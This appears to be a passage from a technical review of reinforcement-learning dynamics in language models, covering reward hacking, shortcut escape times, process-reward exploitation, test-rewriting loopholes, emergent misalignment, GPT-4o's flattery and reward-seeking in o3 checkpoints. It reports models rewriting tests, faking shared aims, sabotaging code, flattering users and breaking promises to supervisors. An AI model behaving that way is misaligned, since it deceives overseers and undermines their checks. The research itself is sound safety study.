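Once failures have disappeared, the escape time is about 1 ÷ (2 × reward gap × starting probability) (see the derivation in the section on exact gradients). Doubling the gap therefore halves the time, and making the intended solution ten times as likely at the start divides it by ten. The last column below adds the failures from the original example, which make up 9.9% of the starting policy's answers.

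| Shortcut's reward | Starting probability of the intended solution | Time units without failures | Time units with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.001 | 1,250 | 57,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 625 | about 5,000 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 500 | about 600 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 125 | about 700 |

Both changes help more when failures are present. A smaller credit weakens the early push towards the shortcut, and a more common intended solution falls less far behind the shortcut before the failures disappear.

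If rewards run from 0 to 1, the trainer can widen a reward gap of 0.4 to at most 1.0, a factor of 2.5, whereas supervised training on worked examples might raise the starting probability a hundredfold. The size of the gap matters even less under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

### Prompts whose rewards barely vary

A group that scores all zeros is the extreme case of a more general problem, which Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, identified. They proved that, for any single prompt,

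size of the gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3),

where L is the length of the answer in tokens and γ measures how strongly the network's outputs can respond to a change in its parameters. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. The average reward does not appear in the bound. The gradient is therefore tiny whenever the policy's likely answers all earn nearly the same, even if they are all poor.

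The experiments used the small pretrained models GPT-2 and T5-base on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets (NarrativeQA, ToTTo and CommonGen) contained many prompts for which the pretrained model's rewards were low on average and barely varied. ToTTo, for instance, asks for a one-sentence description of a table, but the pretrained model often continued the input text instead, so nearly all its answers scored equally badly. Proximal policy optimization raised rewards less on these prompts than on others. The more of these prompts a dataset had, the further reinforcement learning fell behind supervised fine-tuning.

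Poor sampling could also explain this, so Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient. Their models initially spread probability over several wrong labels. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning did not reach a high reward on those inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised training soon reached the maximum. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time needed grows at least as fast as the inverse of the reward variance. This agrees with the coding example, where the reward variance on the plateau is roughly the squared gap times the probability of the intended solution.

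On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses all lowered this reward. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised the average to 0.54. Fine-tuning for 40% of the usual steps on 1% of the labelled inputs was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after full fine-tuning. However, Countdown-Code showed that the fine-tuning examples must be clean.

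### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still give them nearly the same score. If it gave the shortcut 0.60 and the intended solution 0.61, the escape time without failures would be 40 times as long as if it gave the intended solution 1.0.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. The inaccurate model in the proof scores one good answer far above all others. Training time is then at most proportional to 1 ÷ (starting probability of that answer), which matches the tenfold rule above.

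Experiments on Pythia-2.8B tested this idea, using a strong existing reward model as the true reward in place of human preferences. They compared five trained reward models of varying accuracy with a sixth that ranked answers exactly as the true reward did but gave them scores closer together, which lowered the reward variance. Training on the sixth model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate models. Across the rewards tested, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. For the first couple of passes, training on one imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward directly. With longer training, the imperfect models levelled off sooner and could do worse because of reward hacking.

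Reward variance predicts how fast the reward rises at first, but not which strategy produces the rise. In the coding example, partial credit gives the starting policy about 32 times as much reward variance as all-or-nothing scoring. Nearly all of that variance comes from the difference between shortcuts and failures, so partial credit speeds up the move to the shortcut and delays the intended solution. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore the better choice here, despite its lower variance.

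The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and the reward model that raised the true reward most was not the same for every language model. For every policy, the least accurate reward model produced the highest reward variance and the largest gain in measured reward, but without a matching increase in true reward.

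### Scoring the steps

In mathematics, partial credit often comes from a *process reward model*, a network that scores each step of a solution. These scores provide a signal even when the model being trained almost never reaches the right answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 competition problems, with such scores as the only reward.

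One process reward model, from Skywork, estimates the chance of success after each step, and the researchers used its estimate for the last step as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. The researchers then reworded the trained policy's answers to new problems without changing the mathematics, and the average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but given the low accuracy, it can't have come mainly from better solutions.

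The other process reward model, from Qwen, is designed to identify the first error, so the researchers used the lowest step score as the reward. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which had no errors because it included no mathematics. Since 1.0 is the highest possible reward, exploration could not have found a policy with a higher reward.

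This small model solved almost none of the problems, so it would not have learned much from all-or-nothing scoring either. The step scores gave it a signal to learn from, but they rewarded the wrong things.

Multiplying partial credit by the final result closes this loophole. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *RIGHTDIFF* for a model that compares two answers and explains which is better. They argue that a model rewarded only for its verdict learns that length or formatting often predicts the right choice, then invents plausible criteria to justify that choice. The stated reasons can drift while the verdicts stay correct, and once every rollout in a group reaches the right verdict, that reward does nothing to correct the reasons.

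Their reward multiplies the verdict's score (1 if correct, 0 if not) by the share of verified reasons that the explanation matches. If there are four verified reasons, a correct verdict scores 0.75 when the explanation matches three of them and 0.25 when it matches one. A wrong verdict scores zero however good the explanation is, and so does a correct verdict with an empty explanation. The researchers let each statement match at most one reason, so that the model could not match several with one vague statement. They also ignored statements beyond a fixed number, so that it could not gain chance matches by listing dozens of differences.

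If all the verdicts in a group are wrong, every rollout still scores zero under the product. Chen and colleagues avoided most such groups by choosing comparisons that the starting policy judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts.

### Scoring answers alone or in pairs

A *pointwise* reward scores each answer by itself, while a *pairwise* reward depends on which of two answers a judge prefers. Rosu and Wang (2026) tried both when they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover undesirable behaviour. They describe the work in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog.

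The first reward was a pointwise score for how concerning the findings were, with production models as the targets. The second was a yes-or-no score on targets whose system prompts contained a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to exploit both, either by manufacturing alarming findings or by reporting conclusions it had not established. In the next version, a judge compared two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. This reward was harder to exploit, but keeping false alarms rare also required targets with nothing to find. When these benign targets made up half of each batch, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and 99.6 for avoiding false alarms.

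The benign targets matter because, without them, always raising the alarm can score higher than honest auditing. Suppose an auditor earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If every target hides something, always raising the alarm earns 1.0, while an honest auditor that finds 70% of planted behaviours earns 0.7, so training favours always raising the alarm. If half the targets are benign and the honest auditor clears 95% of them, always raising the alarm earns 0.5 and honest auditing earns about 0.83. In this example, honest auditing scores higher once benign targets make up about a quarter of the cases.

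The benefit of comparing pairs is harder to isolate, because the first pointwise reward also used different targets. Comparison may help because a judge who sees two investigations of the same target can notice that only one supports its claims. It also produces a signal when pointwise scores tie at the maximum. But if both investigations use the same trick, the judge has to choose between them on other grounds, and that choice may not favour honesty.

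### When the shortcut and the correct answer earn the same

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) simulated a check that gives full marks to both correct answers and hacks. Using exact gradients, they varied the initial share of hacks among accepted answers. At 10%, both the reward and the share of correct answers rose. At 30%, the share of correct answers rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. The starting policy determined the outcome, as in Countdown-Code.

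They then trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% failures. GRPO then raised the acceptance rate to 99.4%, but only 2.2% of answers were correct. Like hard-coding in SimHack, copying the hint works the same way on every prompt, which probably helped it spread.

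Moya and colleagues prove that the training record looks the same whether every accepted answer is correct or some are hacks, so no monitor can distinguish the two cases using only that record. They therefore audit some accepted answers for correctness. At each step, they compute the change that would make the audited hacks rarer, remove any part that would alter how fast the acceptance rate rises, and add the remainder to the update. The final answers were correct 97.2% of the time when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% of the time when they audited a quarter of them.

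The outcome can also depend on how much reward a policy earns from honest solutions. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems with the same reward and test-replacement loophole as in Wong and colleagues' study. For about ten steps, both models often rewrote the tests, but their solutions failed the new tests too. They then turned to honest attempts. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, replacing them with print statements that could not fail. This pattern appeared with all five random seeds. At step 20, a trainer could have concluded that the policy had abandoned the shortcut, although the reward still favoured it.

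Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, a test missing from the earlier studies of problem difficulty. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models returned to hacking sooner. Hacking therefore spreads faster when reward for honest solutions is scarce, even if the problems and the loophole stay the same.

A direct way to break the tie is to score hacks lower. In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for a detected hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, starting from the policy that their contaminated examples had primed to hack. Hacking stayed below 20% at every setting, and correct answers kept increasing. Larger penalties suppressed hacking more, plausibly because a hack worth 0.75 outscores the average honest attempt until the model solves more than 75% of the problems. This method requires a program that detects edits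 to the test or the problem, but not one that recognises correct answers. The penalties applied from the first step of reinforcement learning, when the policy hardly hacked, so they prevented hacking from taking over, but the experiment did not test whether they could reverse a takeover.

### Changing the reward during a run

Testing whether a better reward can dislodge a settled policy would require letting a language model settle on a loophole, closing it, and measuring how long recovery takes. The nearest substitute is *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which started with six policies that had already trained for 600 steps. The policies had learned to use many headings and lists, which the flawed reward model overvalued. The researchers then edited the reward model and continued training for 200 steps.

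They forecast each change before the run began. For any feature of an answer, the expected change is proportional to

covariance of (the feature, new reward − old reward),

calculated among answers to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. A feature becomes more common if the answers that have it gain more from the edit than those that don't. The forecast explained 82% of the change in headings, lists and length, and it was right about the direction in all 20 cases where it gave the same sign for every policy.

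When the researchers replaced the flawed reward model with one of three better ones, stronger judges rated the answers higher within 30 steps. After 600 steps, these policies could clearly still improve. Yet formatting and length still increased under all three replacements, as forecast. Short trials could also be misleading. When the researchers ranked their artificial edits by the gap between measured reward and the stronger judges' scores, the ranking after about 25 steps had largely reversed by step 200.

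These policies had not settled in the strict sense. Their answers still differed in how much formatting they used, and only 39% ended with a summary, so training had plenty of variation to work with. The experiment shows how a policy responds when alternatives are still common, but not when nearly every rollout takes the same shortcut.

An incomplete fix may only shift the policy to another loophole. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), researchers repeatedly patched loopholes during training in simulated settings. New loopholes kept accumulating over 100 rounds because many patches blocked the visible wording of an exploit but left its mechanism intact. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) also reports that penalising detectable hacks led policies to use hacks the detector missed.

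### How much of the intended solution is left

The covariance formula also suggests that a complete repair should work better when honest attempts are not too rare. If p is the probability of an honest attempt and δ is the amount by which the repair improves the reward for an honest attempt relative to the shortcut, the covariance is p(1 − p)δ. At p = 0.5 it is 0.25δ, and at p = 0.001 it is about 250 times smaller.

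Take the variant in which the shortcut earned 1.0 and honest attempts averaged 0.8. If the trainer closes the loophole so that the shortcut earns 0, honest work has the higher reward, by 0.8. The policy is no longer at the best point of a wrong reward, but it may now be on a plateau:

| Probability of an honest attempt at the repair | Chance that a group of 16 contains a success | Time units until half the attempts are honest |
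|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | about 8 |
| 1% | 12% | about 70 |
| 0.1% | 1.3% | about 630 |
| 0.005% | 0.06% | about 12,500 |

In the bottom row, the policy's average reward is close to zero and almost every group scores all zeros. Razin and colleagues described this combination of poor average reward and hardly any variance in 2023. A harsher penalty for the shortcut would not help much, because it cancels out in any group where every rollout takes the shortcut.

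With exact gradients, the policy would return to honest work along the same path it took to the shortcut. The return would take a quarter of the time, because honest work now earns 0.8 more than the shortcut, whereas the shortcut used to earn 0.2 more than honest work. Recovery is less reliable with sampled training, so the trainer should repair the reward early, while honest attempts still appear in the rollouts.

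If it is too late for that, the trainer can raise p directly, for example with brief supervised training on worked solutions. *IR³* (2026) proposes sampling many answers from a model that has learned to hack, selecting those that score well without hacking, and fine-tuning on them. This can work only if the model still produces some clean answers. Keeping entropy high during the original run may also help. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained this way remained easier to train in new environments.

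Training a new policy from scratch avoids the problem. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on repaired rewards did nearly as well as possible in simulators of traffic, blood glucose and a pandemic. The glucose policy got worse with much longer training, so even the repaired reward could fail under enough optimisation.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint keeps part of the original run. *Long-MDR* (2026) does this for research agents whose entropy keeps falling after the reward stops rising. It restores the last checkpoint from before the collapse, then continues with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. A trainer who has closed a loophole could also return to an earlier checkpoint, choosing it by sampling from several and measuring how often each still makes an honest attempt. In the example above, going back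 from a checkpoint with honest attempts in 0.1% of rollouts to one with 10% would cut the recovery from about 630 time units to about 8.

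## Evidence from large training runs: how behaviours spread outside planted tests

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the loophole or the reward and then observed how the model's behaviour changed during training. Developers of large models train on many environments at once, and they often discover that a behaviour has spread only when testers or users notice it. They then have to trace the behaviour to its cause.

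### Hacking in Anthropic's coding environments

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, came closest to a controlled experiment. They used coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew a model could exploit. Before reinforcement learning, they gave a pretrained model knowledge of the exploits, either in the prompt or by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents. This raised the shortcut's coverage, much as the contaminated examples did in Countdown-Code, and the model learned to hack.

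The model also began to misbehave in ways that the environments had never rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious actors and tried to sabotage code when it worked as a coding agent. Safety training on chat-like prompts then improved its behaviour in chat, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks.

Changing the instructions prevented most of this. When the training prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the model still hacked almost every time, but the broader misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The reward and the exploits had not changed, so they cannot explain the difference. A common interpretation is that a model learns to be the kind of model that breaks rules when it hacks against its instructions, but not when it has permission. The method, called *inoculation prompting*, gives incomplete protection. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive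 Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which the misbehaviour remained but appeared only in certain contexts.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar spread in open models, including the small Olmo-7b. Telling the model about hacks in the prompt led to the worst examples of misbehaviour, but some runs that used synthetic documents had a higher overall rate.

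Hacking does not always lead to broader misbehaviour. Results published in August 2026 showed hacking spreading without it in two large open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b. Both the models and their training differed from Anthropic's, so it is unclear which difference was responsible.

A successful hack earned the maximum reward, as in most of the planted tests, so training was probably moving these models towards the global optimum of a wrong reward function rather than trapping them in a local optimum.

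### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. By OpenAI's account, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. This weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update did well in offline tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide the release measured flattery.

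A small change in the mixture of rewards can make flattering answers score higher than honest ones. Suppose the main reward gives honest answers 0.8 and flattering ones 0.7, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count for 10% of the total, honest answers score 0.77 and flattering ones 0.72. If ratings count for 30%, honest answers score 0.71 and flattering ones 0.76. The ranking changes at 20%, and beyond that point more exploration would only help the policy find flattery sooner. OpenAI solved the immediate problem by going back to the earlier version.

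### Goblins

In 2026, OpenAI described a habit that spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and similar creatures as metaphors. OpenAI traced this to the training of a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, where the reward favoured answers with such metaphors. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins.

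The other third came from answers outside that personality. Shared parameters can carry a habit from one kind of prompt to another, as theory would suggest. OpenAI says habits can also spread when developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later supervised fine-tuning. A habit rewarded in one run can then have higher coverage at the start of the next, even if the new reward neither favours nor penalises it.

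OpenAI could trace this habit because the word "goblin" is easy to count. A tendency to hide mistakes, for example, could spread the same way and be much harder to find.

### The Price equation

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how to explain such changes with an equation from evolutionary biology. George Price published it in 1970 to describe how natural selection shifts a population's average value of a trait between generations. When the equation is applied to a language model, a trait can be any measurable property of an answer, and a training update takes the place of a generation.

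Let s(a) be the trait score of answer a, for example 1 if it mentions a goblin and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average of s over the policy's answers. A training update multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight ω(a), which is its new probability divided by its old one. The new trait level is therefore the average of ω × s under the old policy. Because the new probabilities must sum to one, the average of ω is exactly 1, so subtracting the old level gives

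change in T = average of (ω × s) − (average of ω) × (average of s) = covariance of ω and s.

Suppose a reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, and one update multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and of each wrong answer by 0.8:

| Answer | Share before | Weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, mentions a goblin | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Correct, no goblin | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
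| Wrong, mentions a goblin | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Wrong, no goblin | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |

The share of answers with goblins rises from 40% to 44%. The covariance gives the same increase of 0.04, since the average of ω × s is 0.44 and the product of the two averages is 0.40. Goblins contributed nothing to the reward, but their share rose because they were more common in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*.

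If further updates of this kind removed all the wrong answers, the share of answers with goblins would level off at 60%, which was their share of the correct answers at the start. It could rise higher if training locked in one equally rewarded strategy over another, because answers with goblins are already the majority of correct answers.

The full equation has a second term, which multiplies ω by the change in each answer's trait score and averages the products. This term is zero for traits visible in the text, because an answer that mentions a goblin still mentions it after the update. It matters for traits measured inside the network, where the same answer can produce different activity after an update.

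### Testing the equation on language models

Soubki and colleagues first simulated a policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the answers. Some answers also had a trait that did not affect reward but was correlated, positively or negatively, with quality. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

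They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt said that another person had suggested one of the four options, and only a correct answer earned reward. The suggestion was correct in 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of cases, depending on the training condition. To measure deference, the researchers showed the model 512 questions with two different wrong suggestions and recorded whether its answer changed with the suggestion. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. In the 10% and 25% conditions, and in a control without suggestions, the effect was close to zero. The sum of the estimated covariances matched the measured change to within 0.033 in every condition.

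This is a good test of the equation but a less clear case of hitchhiking. The researchers compare hitchhiking to a widowbird's long tail, which can accompany fitness without causing it. Deference here is a shortcut, because following a suggestion that is right 90% of the time earns reward directly. In the 50% condition, deference may also have been a trap. Always following the suggestion earns 0.5 on average, so deference was a trap if the same model could have learned to calculate the right answer more than half the time.

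A second experiment tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base during 20 updates on school mathematics. The researchers trained only the layers above the one they measured, so each answer's trait score stayed fixed. Features initially associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. Most of the change happened within about five updates, although accuracy kept improving, so auditing only the final model would not show when the features changed.

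The initial correlation with reward therefore roughly predicted the direction of change. But the equation requires the weights ω, which a trainer knows only after the update, so it can explain changes but not predict them. SimHack's simulator, described earlier, is meant to predict such changes for one kind of behaviour.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed it and tested it on several training pipelines and models. They aim to identify which pressure causes a bad trait, so that a trainer can change that pressure instead of targeting the trait itself. For large runs in particular, the framework predicts that more varied training with the same total compute favours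 strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

In this literature, *reward-seeking* means acting on beliefs about what the scoring process rewards. It differs from reward hacking because a model can learn to hack, for example by skipping difficult tests, without representing a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

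*Physics of RL* sets out a toy model behind the prediction. In each rollout, the policy either reasons about the reward or relies on a habit that suits the environment. Three quantities describe an environment: how often the policy reasons about reward, how well it does when it reasons this way, and how well it does otherwise. Each kind of rollout improves with practice at a rate that depends on how often the policy uses it, and both can eventually reach a perfect score.

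In a single environment, reward-seeking can displace the local habit by starting with a higher success rate and spreading before the habit catches up, or by starting with the same success rate and improving faster. If reward-seeking is rare at first, the local habit will usually catch up before reward-seeking spreads.

Training on more environments helps reward-seeking if it transfers between them better than local habits do. Asking what a grader will check is useful almost anywhere, whereas knowing that one environment expects dates in a certain format is useful only there. The escape formula from the section on exact gradients gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose reward-seeking starts at a probability of 0.001 and succeeds 0.4 more often than the local habit. In a single environment, it then needs about 1,250 time units to reach a probability of one half, so it remains rare if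 the local habit catches up after 100 units. Now suppose the policy trains on 24 environments in parallel, and the push towards reward-seeking in each carries over at half strength to every other. The total push is then 12.5 times as strong, and reward-seeking reaches one half in about 100 units, just as the local habit catches up. With a starting probability of 0.0001, it would need 249 environments to do so.

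Simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar trade-off. On a log-log plot, the number of environments at which reward-seeking takes over forms a nearly straight line against its starting probability. In the rough calculation, fixing the compute budget doesn't change the result if the run is long enough, because spreading the same training over more environments slows the local habits and reward-seeking by the same factor.

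The prediction depends on reward-seeking giving an advantage on average and transferring at least as well as local skills. *Physics of RL* also assumes that practising a task in the ordinary way doesn't make the reward-seeking rollouts any better at it, and calls this assumption unrealistic. A reader's comment on the post points out that arithmetic also transfers widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of checking one's work or working out what the user wants. Varied training should favour these strategies too, so the model gives no reason to expect reward-seeking in particular unless reward-seeking scores higher when the strategies lead to different actions.

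Some evidence from a production model suggests that representing the grader internally helps a model earn reward. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently depending on how easily it could exploit them, and that this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the training reward fell. This is only suggestive, because interfering with a network can reduce its performance for unrelated reasons.

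### Successive checkpoints of o3

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for reward-seeking in a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. A model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell these apart, the researchers gave the model false beliefs under which the grader's rewards conflicted with the developers' intentions.

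Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint on synthetic memos, articles and papers. The first copy's documents described a grader that preferred list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who preferred ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers measured reward-seeking by how much more often the first copy wrote comprehensions than the second did. The documents included users' preferences because the model might otherwise have inferred that users wanted the same thing as the grader.

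The researchers repeated this for three points of coding style, six pairs of authorities and four checkpoints, and tested the results on 14 coding tasks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Its preferences among those three changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to the documents. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task that involved a promise, but results were mixed on two others.

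The promise task had a more serious version. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete the work only by using it. This time the documents set completing the task against honesty, with the grader on one side and OpenAI's leadership on the other. The model broke its promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
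|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before the researchers changed its beliefs, the late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate. Documents describing a grader that rewarded completion therefore changed its behaviour little, and most of the difference came from documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty. The model may already have been acting as if only completion counted, which was plausibly true of its training.

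A model that acts on its beliefs about reward can also misjudge what a setting rewards, so a behaviour can appear where it earns nothing. For example, a model might recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but conclude that the test rewards obedience. By the end of capabilities-focused training, OpenAI saw such elaborate reasoning about oversight in some scenarios that it was hard to tell whether the model believed it was in training.

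These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking, but they do not test the prediction about variety, because the four checkpoints differ in training time and there was no comparison run with fewer kinds of environment. Højmark and colleagues also caution that they studied a single run.

Their measurements on two other models suggest that variety isn't necessary. Redwood Research had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks until they learned to edit the unit tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the exploits, so the trained models had apparently learned something more general than how to edit a test file. This also qualifies the August finding on the same two base models, because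 a model can become more sensitive to its grader without misbehaving in other tests.

### An attempt to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear.

This could mean that Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking, perhaps because it was shorter or less varied than o3's. It could also mean that the method missed reward-seeking that was present. Højmark and colleagues needed many rounds of adjustment before their documents reliably affected behaviour, so they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by training a version of Olmo to follow its grader and checking whether the method detects it, as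 Højmark and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b.

Further reinforcement learning changed a related behaviour in the Olmo family. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares Olmo-3-32B-Think with Olmo-3.1-32B-Think, which was trained on the same data but with about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The later model mentioned roughly twice as often that it might be in a test. The two Olmo results are compatible because a model can mention a test without acting to please the grader. The increase also occurred without any added variety in the training data.

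The evidence linking reinforcement learning to reward-seeking consists of one large run, two models deliberately trained to hack, and an unsuccessful replication. No one has yet directly tested the prediction that a variety of training environments drives reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* proposes fine-tuning a model until reward-seeking is fairly common, then training on increasingly large subsets of the environments to see whether weaker initial fine-tuning is enough as the subsets grow.

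### Behaviours and motives from before the run

Some behaviours attributed to reinforcement learning may come from earlier training. Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that many of Gemini's behaviours were set before reinforcement learning began. This agrees with the smaller experiments, in which the starting policy often determined which strategy training amplified. Geodesic focuses its research on the model just before reinforcement learning, because pretraining and supervised fine-tuning have by then shaped much of what the later run will reinforce.

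*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends the point from actions to motives. It defines a motive as a high-level internal feature that helps determine what the model writes, without claiming that the model feels anything. It argues that a reward can evaluate only the combinations of motive and action that the policy samples, so training can reinforce only the motives that come up during exploration.

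Suppose that 100 rollouts pass the tests on a coding task. In 90 of them the model is trying to meet the user's needs, and in 10 it is trying to satisfy the tests. The code is equally good, so every rollout gets the same reward, and training reinforces each motive roughly in proportion to its share. If the model had been trying to satisfy the tests in all 100, training could not have reinforced the other motive, even with a perfect check of the code. Trainers could therefore influence which motives are reinforced by changing which ones appear in the rollouts, for example through the prompt. Inoculation prompting may work this way. The prompt permits the hack, so the model can produce the same hack without being willing to break rules.

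The argument is mainly theoretical, and it is strongest when the motives earn the same reward. Once they lead to different actions, their rewards can differ, and training can favour the one that earns more. On a task with a faulty test, trying to pass the tests earns more than trying to meet the user's needs. If such tasks are common, a policy that started with good motives will tend to lose them, just as the initially honest policies in Geodesic's simulations moved towards the hack. Shaping exploration can therefore influence which motive a policy learns when several earn the same reward, but the reward still needs to be accurate.

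### One run per model

In each of these cases, a record of one run can't show whether the run could have ended differently. The same published training curve could come from a starting policy that finds a better strategy in half of its reruns or in only one out of a hundred.

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, 60 times for 600 steps each. The model answered questions, mostly about itself, and then chose its own reward from 0 to 9. Every run used the same prompts in the same order, with one of two ways of asking for the score, yet the runs produced very different models. Some claimed to have feelings, one became a party loyalist, and another learned to announce that its draft deserved full marks. Anyone who had seen only one run could easily have mistaken its result for the general effect of self-reward. An external reward would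 probably have made the runs more alike, so large production runs may vary much less, but developers rarely repeat them to find out.

Successive checkpoints don't fill this gap. The four o3 checkpoints show that the model's sensitivity to its grader increased over time, but they all come from the same training trajectory. The Price equation can't fill it either, because it uses only the answers that the policy sampled. If the policy never tried a strategy, the rollouts can't show whether it would have scored worse than the shortcut or far better.
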